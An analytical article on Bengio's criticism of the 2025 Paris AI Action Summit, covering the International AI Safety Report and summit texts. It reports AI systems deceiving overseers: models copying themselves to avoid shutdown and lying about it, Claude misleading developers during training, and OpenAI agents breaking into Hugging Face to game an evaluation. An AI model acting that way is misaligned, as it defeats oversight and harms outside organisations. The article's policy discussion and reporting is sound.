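# Yoshua Bengio's criticism of the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

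## The AI Safety Report and the summits before Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The day after it closed, the Axios article *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quoted a post on X by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that the timescale of AI's major risks should make world leaders take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Some other attendees were more content. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, told Axios that important discussions about safety were taking place in Paris, even if the official decisions brought no tangible progress.

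Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with two other AI pioneers. He also chaired the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or the Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had ordered. They received it twelve days before the Paris summit opened. The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI, such as the models behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task.

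In an interview for TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* in mid-2024, Bengio said that the leading companies were not matching their work on more capable models with work on safety. He also rejected the idea that attention to extreme risks takes attention away from bias, misinformation or jobs. He compared the two concerns to preventing climate change, which is longer-term, and adapting to it, which is shorter-term, and said governments need to do both.

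### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Safety Report began at the first summit in the series, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments there signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on AI risks, and agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that the British chair issued on the second day, sets out the terms. Britain had commissioned Bengio to lead the work and would supply the secretariat. The report would cover only the capabilities and risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI of the time. It would summarise existing research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. The United States, China, France and India were among the countries at Bletchley Park, and France and India later co-chaired the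 Paris summit.

The second summit was in Seoul in May 2024. Bengio's group published an interim version of the report on 17 May, and Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that they delivered it in Seoul on 22 May. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, had said in a UK government press release that it would play a substantial role in the summit's discussions. The summit also produced the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks and governments promised to work on risk thresholds. According to Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025), ten countries and the EU also pledged to set up public AI safety institutes and link them in a network. France was one of the countries that later launched an institute.

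The full Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025. Its purpose was explicit in the title of the British press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. On 6 February, Bengio presented the findings at the École normale supérieure in Paris, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025).

The French government, whose Paris summit Bengio later criticised, had helped to sponsor his work on the Safety Report and had publicly endorsed its purpose. It nominated its national coordinator for AI, Guillaume Avrin, to the report's advisory panel. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, signed a joint foreword with her British counterpart, Peter Kyle. They wrote that the report laid the foundation for the talks in Paris and that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety", and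 they promised to support bold action to master the risks.

### How the experts worked

Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel to which thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (the club of mostly rich economies) each nominated a member. They nominated only the panel, although Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) gives the impression that governments and international bodies nominated all 96. The rest were a writing group, mostly from universities and research institutes, and senior advisers. The advisers had differing outlooks. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned in public that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist with a reputation for scepticism about such forecasts. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed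 drafts, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

The report followed the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. Bengio's group reviewed research published before 5 December 2024 and ran no experiments of its own. It judged the quality of each source, for example by checking whether a study described its methods and dealt fairly with objections, and set out where researchers agreed and disagreed. Some sources had not been peer reviewed, because the field moves faster than journals. The experts also listed the gaps in the evidence for each risk.

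The AI Safety Report left out policy, as its contributors had been instructed. In an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday, Bengio called it a "synthesis" and said it did not aim to "propose a particular way to evaluate systems or anything". He also said the contributors disagreed about when AI might surpass human abilities and what would follow. "Some scenarios are very beneficial. Some are terrifying," he said.

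The Safety Report did not assess the benefits of AI, which it called vast, and it stated that sound policymaking has to weigh benefits and risks together. A summit could therefore discuss the benefits without ignoring the science. The Safety Report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its chair, any other contributor or any government. Bengio's criticism of the Paris summit was his own, and the other 95 experts did not sign it.

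### The findings of January 2025

The experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use covers deliberate harm by fraudsters, makers of fake intimate images, propagandists, hackers, and anyone who wants a biological or chemical weapon. In the weapons chapter, Bengio and the other experts reported tests that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had run on its model o1. Evaluators preferred the model's plans for producing biological threats to plans by people with a relevant doctorate 72% of the time. On questions about releasing a biological weapon, accuracy rose from 15% for a May 2024 model to 80% for o1, released that September. OpenAI responded by raising its own rating of the biological risk from "low" to "medium".

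OpenAI ran these tests on its own product and had not measured whether o1 helped novices. Nor had anyone published a trial in which novices did laboratory work under a model's guidance. Turning a plan into a weapon also still takes materials, expertise and skilled manual work. The finding was that one barrier had dropped quickly, but the experts could not tell how effective the remaining ones would be.

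Malfunctions are harms that no user intends, such as false medical advice, biased decisions and, in the most extreme case, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The experts agreed that the AI of the time could not cause loss of control, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the outcome could be as severe as human extinction.

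Most of the debate concerns systems that would actively undermine human control. Such a system would need both the capabilities to do so and a tendency to use them against its overseers. There was a little evidence on both. A research organisation that tested o1 for OpenAI found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which here means reaching a goal by evading oversight. The evidence on tendencies came from a system that researchers had trained to write summaries by rewarding the ones human raters liked. The raters were short of time, and the summaries became more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters took for real.

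There is also a theoretical argument that a capable system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach if no overseer can interfere. Some researchers have formalised this argument mathematically, but key versions assume that every way a system might generalise from its training is equally likely, which is wrong. Nobody can directly observe the "goals" of a real model, either. In January 2025, the case for loss of control rested on rudimentary signs and a plausible argument. That is enough to justify worry and research, but far from enough to support a forecast.

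Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and not from the abilities of any one model. The experts listed six: disruption of the labour market, a research gap between countries, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, loss of privacy and breaches of copyright. They concluded that general-purpose AI was likely to displace workers, but could not say how many or when. One study estimated that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The effects measured so far were much smaller. Another study found that, four months after its release, ChatGPT had cut the number of writing jobs on an online marketplace by 2% and the monthly earnings of writers there by 5.2%. Many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses.

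This last group overlaps with what France wanted to discuss. Torchio lists the future of work among the five themes of the Paris summit and notes that President Emmanuel Macron had widened the agenda to include climate and energy use. A summit could therefore discuss a fair part of the Safety Report without addressing biological weapons or loss of control.

The urgency of the more extreme risks depends on how fast AI improves. The experts wrote that progress in the coming months and years could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that both expert opinion and the available evidence were compatible with each. The case for rapid progress drew on recent trends. On a test of mathematical problem-solving, AI systems scored about 5% in 2021 and 94.8% three years later. Developers had also been increasing the computing power used to train their leading models about fourfold a year. At that rate,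 some models would use roughly 100 times the training computation of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030. The experts judged this feasible if investment held up, but expected shortages of data, chips, money or electricity to slow the growth after 2030.

The case for expecting slower progress was that more computing power might not keep making AI more capable, since that link is an observed pattern with no guarantee of continuing. High test scores were also poor predictors of performance on real work. In one set of experiments, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) beat human engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but lost when both had eight hours or more.

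The report was published less than two months after the experts stopped writing, but in that time OpenAI announced early results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a chair's note in the first person, warning readers that the risk assessments were already behind the technology. He wrote that o3 outperformed many human experts on some of the hardest tests in programming and science, and that it had achieved a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that he had until recently thought out of reach. He took this as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He added that there was no evidence yet about what o3 could do outside of tests.

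### The evidence dilemma

The experts wrote that AI's rapid progress leaves policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm or unable to undo it. The dilemma is worst when risks emerge suddenly. The experts gave the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Schools can recover from that, but a late response to an engineered disease would do far more harm.

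Waiting is also less safe than it looks, because AI companies know much more about their models than governments do and often share little before release. Companies may already have the evidence that officials are waiting for. Competition adds to the risk by pushing companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority.

To make the choice less stark, a developer or regulator can decide in advance which test results would trigger which safeguards, or a regulator can require developers to give evidence of safety before they release a model. Such rules impose little burden while the danger is hypothetical, and they take effect without a new political debate if it becomes real. The safety frameworks and risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments are rules of this kind.

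The experts did not tell governments which of the two errors is worse, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) restates the dilemma without resolving it. They came closest to a warning on loss of control, where they said that if progress turned out to be extremely rapid, and if dangerous tendencies in AI systems were common and hard to detect, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time to prepare. In the same passage they reminded policymakers that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise. Bengio's complaint about the Paris summit emphasises the danger of waiting. It depends on his judgement that time is short, which someone could dispute while accepting every finding in the Safety Report.

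## What Bengio said about the Paris summit

Before the Paris summit, Bengio said he looked forward to the "important discussions" there. He wrote this in the last of 21 posts on Bluesky summarising the Safety Report when it came out on 29 January 2025. In the same post, which appears in a partial copy of his feed, he thanked the countries and international bodies that had supported the work.

### Warnings before the summit

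On 6 February, four days before the summit opened, Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure. The report recommends no policies, but according to an AFP story carried by Free Malaysia Today, Bengio called for heavier international regulation and more safety research. He said safety research received "a tiny fraction" of the money going into AI, and that without government intervention he did not know "how we're going to get through this".

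Bengio told the audience that AI was already producing fake and misleading content, and that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily appearing". In the longer term, he feared a loss of control, perhaps to AI systems with "their own will to survive". He also worried about competition, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and powerful model in January, which he said had "sped up the race".

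Bengio was most afraid that humanity "could disappear within 10 years". The Safety Report contains no such estimate, and its contributors disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible. Bengio expressed this personal fear while presenting the report, so listeners could easily have mistaken it for one of the scientific findings.

Shortly before the summit opened, Bengio sat on a panel in Paris with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, now an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* (2025), Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" report. She said the Chinese translation was about 400 pages and she had not finished it.

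The joke had a point, since few of the leaders who came to Paris can have read the report. The English version came out less than two weeks before the summit and has 298 pages, by the count of the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). Bengio's group issued an interim update in October 2025 because AI was moving too fast for an annual report, and the 2026 edition is almost 80 pages shorter.

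Fu and Bengio disagreed more seriously about open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and modify. Fu argued that openness was the most effective way to prevent harm because it gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She added that the secrecy of the technology giants "makes people nervous". Bengio objected that criminals can use open technology too. But he conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI has not shared.

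The concession does not settle the argument in Fu's favour, because finding a flaw is easier than removing it. According to the second Safety Report, published a year later (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and users can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring them. The report also acknowledges that releasing weights has large benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources.

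Fu and Bengio agreed more on international cooperation. Fu regretted that hostility between the United States and China was harming joint work on AI risks, and Bengio has since urged both countries to cooperate. In the same week, Bengio told the Guardian about a "mental block", which he explained at more length in 2026.

### The verdict on X

Bengio assessed the summit in three sentences on X, all of which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025). He credited the summit with "important discussions", notably about innovations in health and the environment, but said these promises would come true only if "we address with realism" the urgent question of the risks from frontier models. In the last two sentences, which Axios quoted, he described what science shows about the risks and said that the summit had missed an opportunity.

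The opening sentence is aimed at people who cared more about AI's benefits than its dangers. Bengio told them that they would not get the benefits unless they dealt with the risks. Taken literally, this is too strong, because in December 2025 he wrote in TIME's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks* that AI was "already bringing tremendous benefits", citing examples from health and climate research, although he thought the risks were still far from under control. A weaker claim, which Bengio and colleagues made in the 2026 report, is easier to defend. They wrote that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption, so AI will not reach its full potential without good risk management.

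Bengio criticised the summit as a whole and "world leaders", without naming France, President Macron or any other government. He also did not mention the Paris statement or the refusal of the United States and Britain to sign it, so it is unclear whether he objected to the programme, the wording of the final text or the lack of new commitments. He may have been tactful because France had backed the Safety Report and India, the co-chair, was to host the next summit. Mowshowitz, who thought the summit had damaged international cooperation, listed Bengio among those who "need to summarize the outcomes politely".

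In his post, Bengio also left out most of what he had said at the École normale supérieure five days before the summit closed. He did not specify which risks he meant, how soon he expected them, or what leaders should have done beyond taking the risks "much more seriously".

Bengio's appeal to science also needs qualifying. The Safety Report gave good grounds for saying that AI poses major risks, but left their timing open. Whether that "requires" more urgency from governments depends on how much risk they should accept, which is a question of values as well as science.

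Bengio also did not complain in the post about how the summit had treated the Safety Report, but other people did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, wrote that the report "has no place" at the summit and that people were discussing it "in a little hotel room offsite". Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the event to an imaginary climate summit that ignored the IPCC. Wildeford called France "dangerously wrong to dismiss" the report. Not all of these critics were detached observers, since Casper was one of the writers of the 2026 edition, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and other critics worked in the same small field of AI safety.

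Bengio is not known to have made the same charge in the following months, though the record of his posts and interviews is incomplete. The partial copy of his Bluesky feed has nothing on the summit between the launch of the report in January and a medal he received at the end of February. He could have made the complaint elsewhere, but the post on X is not enough evidence to attribute it to him.

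### Later summits

Bengio criticized the Paris summit, not summits in general. He called it a missed opportunity, which implies that it could have achieved something, and he kept attending such meetings. He addressed the UN Security Council in September 2025 and spoke at the Paris Peace Forum in October.

His clearest comment on what summits can do came in February 2026, on the day the second Safety Report appeared. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio: 'The ball is in policymakers' hands'* (2026), he said he did not expect any treaties from the AI Impact Summit that India was hosting later that month. But he said coordination between countries "can be informal" and events like the Indian summit "really help". Speaking as a researcher and not as the report's chair, he added that a binding agreement was in countries' rational interest, because each wants the others to follow rules. He cited nuclear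 risk management as a precedent.

This is a modest standard, and the Paris summit arguably met part of it, since leaders and experts did talk there, as Bengio acknowledged at the time. His two positions are consistent only if the standard also requires the talks to address the severe risks, urgently enough to change what governments do. A friendly exchange about AI in hospitals would then be worth having, but it would not count as coordination on safety.

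On 20 February 2026, Bengio discussed the Safety Report on a panel with Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) summarises the session. Bengio wanted experts to assess the risk from each AI capability separately, because AI systems are good at some tasks and bad at others. He also wanted scientists to communicate rigorously so that false claims do not mislead policymakers. He and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser on the report, thought a step was missing between the evidence and legislation, which scientists could fill by setting out possible policies without telling governments which to choose.

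That suggestion implies that the French hosts were not responsible for one cause of the disappointment in Paris. The Safety Report had to leave out policy, so the leaders there had a long description of the dangers but no agreed set of policies to debate.

Bengio's calls for international action became more insistent as the year went on. In April he argued that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic with strong cybersecurity abilities, showed the urgent need for international cooperation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*). In July, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, a GZERO Media interviewer asked him whether experts were asking the wrong questions or leaders were ignoring the right answers.

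According to the transcript, Bengio blamed "mental blocks about things that are not in our here and now". He said the consequences of building machines smarter than people sound like science fiction but follow logically from the evidence. He also mentioned the many interests at play and the public's superficial understanding of AI.

Mental blocks may well explain why some politicians do not engage with extreme risks, but they don't explain well why specialists disagree, such as the sceptics who worked on the first Safety Report. A minister who sides with those sceptics may have thought about the problem, even if the minister is wrong.

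In Geneva, Bengio also proposed that developers should have to show the government or independent scientists that their systems will be safe before doing anything that could harm people. He pointed out that this is already the rule for planes, cars, meat and drugs. His post on the Paris summit does not propose this kind of remedy.

Bengio himself says that neither scientists nor companies know how to make sure that an AI system has the goals they ask for. He and his colleagues had also found that safety tests were becoming less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. If regulators demanded strong proof of safety today, the most capable models might not pass, and the requirement would act as a pause, while accepting weak proof would offer little protection. Bengio would probably accept the pause, but many of the governments that came to Paris to attract investment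 would not.

In September he told AFP that the world had to govern AI "through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" and compared the challenge to nuclear weapons. The interview, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), also covers the political obstacles. That week President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes", while Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI companies to talks on how to pace the technology.

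A week later Bengio addressed the UN Security Council again. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he called for licences and liability insurance for frontier AI, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design. He put much more of the blame on companies than he had after Paris, telling the council that the race they say they are trapped in was "the product of choices" they themselves had made.

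However, he said he was encouraged that the UN Secretary-General and many national leaders had spoken that week in favour of controlling frontier AI. He had found such statements lacking in Paris. His tone has stayed urgent since. A November interview is titled *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (CBS News, 2026).

### How near the major risks were

Bengio gave no date in his post, so the fairest test is whether major risks came close enough in the next year or two that leaders should have been preparing for them in February 2025. The answer differs by risk.

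The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In late 2025, attackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a hacking campaign. Bengio told Transformer that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block them. He and his colleagues were more cautious in their report, writing that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

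The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. During 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. Bengio put it more strongly in TIME, writing that developers had reported models crossing "new thresholds" of biological risk during the same period. But a company can treat a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, without showing that the model has made anyone more dangerous.

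Hong and colleagues tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. This kind of evidence was missing when the first Safety Report came out. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is evidence against the idea that AI had already turned beginners into capable biologists by the summer after the Paris summit, but it was too small to rule out a modest effect. It also did not test trained biologists or the more capable models of 2026. In biology, Bengio's February 2025 warning therefore remains a reason for precaution rather than a prediction that has come true.

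Some of the wider social risks also developed slowly. The 2026 report found no effect of AI on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers showed signs of falling in a few occupations such as writing. People were using AI for manipulation, but not yet widely.

Loss of control is the risk Bengio fears most, and the one on which the evidence changed most quickly. In February 2026 he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and cited early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. According to the report he published the same day, current systems still lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but relevant abilities, such as working autonomously, had improved. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

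Five months later, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection, and that the dangers were "real and imminent".

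The breach is much better evidence than the laboratory signs of January 2025, since the agents acted against their developer's wishes and harmed an outside organisation. It still falls well short of loss of control, because people discovered and investigated it. It also does not prove Bengio's suggestion in Paris that AI systems want to survive, since the agents seem to have been pursuing a good score.

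The attack came seventeen months after the Paris summit, less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty or set up a regulator. This supports Bengio's view that leaders should have begun earlier, but it cannot show that he was right to say in February 2025 that science had already established how near the danger was.

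## What the summit's programme and final statement show

Bengio named no remedy in his post, so a fair standard for judging the Paris summit is what governments had agreed at the two earlier summits. France and India had signed the texts from both.

### The texts of the three summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK government published their statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed "unintended issues of control" among the dangers. The declaration also covers bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries.

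The signatories wanted the developers of powerful systems to test them for safety. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU discussed joint work on testing with the main AI companies. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), France took part, as did Mistral, the best-known French AI developer.

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

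The ministers planned to work out risk thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The British government presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The ministers also looked forward to receiving the final Safety Report before the summit.

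The ministers' promise was weak because it was only a plan with an ambition. All 27 countries, including Britain and the United States, had made it, so France could not have kept it alone. But the ministers had made Paris the deadline, so the summit's final statement was the obvious place to report progress or set a new date.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministerial statement | Paris statement |
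|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Catastrophic" harm, with most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons | None; the only risks are to information integrity |
| Control | Unintended "issues of control" | Models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves | Nothing |
| Testing | Safety tests and evaluations by developers; public tools for testing | Outside evaluations; shared guidelines from safety institutes | Nothing on safety tests; "audit" is one item in a plan for public-interest AI |
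| Next steps | Shared science, risk-based policies, more safety summits | Threshold proposals and the final Safety Report before Paris | A UN dialogue and scientific panel; observatories for energy and jobs; work on transparency |

The final Paris text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of signatories, has six numbered paragraphs. The word "safety" appears four times in it and "risks" once. Most of these mentions are in the fifth paragraph, which opens with the claim that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Bengio argued much the same in the first sentence of his post on X.

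In the same paragraph, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The difference matters in diplomatic language. A commentary on the eTrade for all website, which welcomed the summit's change of direction, described "noted" as falling just short of ignoring the commitments. The signatories then promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity, including disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. They mention neither risk thresholds nor the Safety Report.

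The summit's official documents still mentioned AI safety, but they no longer described severe harm or made any new commitment to prevent it. The signatories praised the earlier work on safety and added almost nothing to it. Some accounts of the summit overstated this change. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents.

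In the final statement, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. One possible defence of them is that they expected the UN to take over. But in February 2025 the panel was only a plan, whereas the International AI Safety Report was finished and France had helped to sponsor it.

### The leaked draft

The newsletter Transformer published the full text of a draft statement in *Leaked* the week before the summit. The draft is dated 30 January, one day after Bengio's group released the Safety Report, so the report can have had little influence on the drafting unless officials used an advance copy.

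The safety paragraph in the final statement is identical to the one in the draft, although critics had objected to the draft while the organisers still had time to revise it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "a wasted opportunity" with no action on risk. Herbie Bradley, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute, said it contained nothing concrete on government testing of AI.

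The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy that the EU's member states received on 7 February, has the same paragraph. It differs substantively from the final text in one sentence, on existing work in AI governance.

American pressure does not easily explain the omissions. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled a Times report that the United States had set three conditions for the text: no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text refers to the environment and the United Nations, so the United States got at most one of the three. Existential risk was already missing on 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office.

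### The programme and the money

The organisers divided the summit's work into five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the summit's three main objectives as wide access to "independent, safe and reliable AI", technology that does less harm to the environment, and effective governance that includes more countries.

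The stated plans for the trust theme were fairly ambitious. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised to continue the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and to address cybersecurity and the "serious risks that could result from malicious use". They argued that Bletchley had started the search for a scientific consensus and that the next step was to build open technical tools and common standards. They did not mention loss of control in this passage.

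They also promised to "take stock" of the safety commitments that leading AI companies had made, but that part of the plan seems to have failed. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the programme left out any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks at Seoul. CSIS likewise found that none of these companies presented its framework at the event, and that they talked about new products instead.

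The main venue, the Grand Palais, had sessions on another kind of safety. On 10 February, the head of the OECD was due to attend a high-level roundtable on trust, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025). The same day, Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, called on developers to prioritise safe AI. Africanews' *Paris AI summit* (2025) also describes a plan for a shared collection of software against hate speech and child sexual abuse. Free tools against these serious harms are useful, but they have little to do with the risks from frontier models that Bengio wrote about.

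Investment dominated the announcements. President Macron said France had secured commitments of €109 billion, mostly private money, over the next few years. Von der Leyen, for the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe. A group of companies and investors pledged €150 billion of this, and the other €50 billion came from the Commission's own initiative. CSIS, which reports these sums, lists no comparable funding for safety research. Bengio had complained about this imbalance days earlier.

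The main new institution was a foundation for public-interest AI, which is meant to pay for shared datasets, open models and training, especially for countries with few AI resources. Before the summit, Bello expected it to have €2.5 billion over five years (*Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, 2025). A footnote in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, in the version from the Élysée, the French president's office (2025), lists nine founding countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Germany and India. The foundation's plans included some tools for online safety. For people who worry that a few companies control AI, the foundation was an achievement, and more concrete than most summit promises.

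### Where Bengio presented the Safety Report

Before the summit, there was good reason to expect the Safety Report to feature prominently. Torchio notes that Bengio had presented the interim version at Seoul, and the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, had linked the full version to the Paris talks. Bello, who works on summits for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme AI risks, listed the report among the expected deliverables.

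Bengio did present the report in Paris several times. After the session at the École normale supérieure on 6 February, he spoke on 11 February at the offices of a law firm, August Debouzy. The think tank Renaissance Numérique had organised the event with Microsoft and an industry group. Its programme, *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, listed him for ten minutes from 5.45pm. The panel that followed included officials from the OECD and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

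He probably also presented it at the summit's official scientific conference, which the Institut Polytechnique de Paris hosted on 6 and 7 February. More than 3,800 people attended, three French ministers came, and Bouverot helped to open the conference. An attendee's account, the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, describes Bengio's presentation alongside a talk by Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a sceptic about current models, who spoke at the conference. However, the host's round-up, *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), quotes LeCun and several others but doesn't mention Bengio or the report.

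Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* gives a different account, saying that the report was "quite literally pushed into a back room" as a side event. Ó hÉigeartaigh also put it in a back room in his RUSI article, where he wrote that the off-site hotels hosted talks on security threats and company safety frameworks. He had earlier said that the report itself was discussed in a hotel. He may have meant two different sessions, but neither version identifies the room.

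These complaints are fair about 10 and 11 February, when there is no sign that anyone presented the report to the leaders or on the main stage. But they are misleading about the week as a whole. CSIS described Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events, some of which were part of the official programme.

Officials had also done some of the work on risk thresholds that ministers asked for at Seoul, but none of it appeared in the final statement. On 7 February, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held an official side event at the scientific conference, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that the organisation had recently run an expert survey and a public consultation on the subject.

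Bello understood the scientific days as a way to give diplomats an overview on which to base the summit talks. If so, a presentation there was a sensible way to brief governments. But the organisers had already drafted the outcome, and anything diplomats learned on 6 or 7 February had no visible effect on the safety paragraph they approved a few days later.

### The organisers' reasons

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, said loss of control was left off the agenda because there was "no evidence" of that risk. Transformer reported this as a dismissal of catastrophic risks in general, which is too broad, since her press kit promised work on serious malicious use. But the organisers encouraged that reading. In the press kit, Bouverot described the aim as a shift "from science fiction to reality", and Campos and Touzet, in an account published by RUSI, said they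 saw banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Some evidence that AI models could deceive people and try to avoid shutdown had appeared shortly before the summit. In December 2024, the testing organisation Apollo Research put leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, into a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. That same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research showed Claude misleading its developers during training.

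At the law firm, Bengio described experiments of the first kind. Van de Blankevoort (2025) reports in *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* that he said a model "tries to escape" when it reads that a new version will replace it. He feared that more capable systems might do this without anyone catching them.

The experiments do not show that AI in early 2025 could escape human control. The researchers had invented the scenarios, the models failed to escape, and "self-preservation" was Bengio's interpretation of the models' behaviour. If Bouverot meant that no existing system could escape, the Safety Report supports her. Her statement was wrong about the evidence, though, because researchers had just observed deception, which is one of the abilities that would make a future loss of control possible.

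Bouverot also said the organisers wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. The Safety Report was the best available statement of that consensus, and it also described the disagreement about loss of control. Leaders could have acknowledged that disagreement in one sentence without taking a side.

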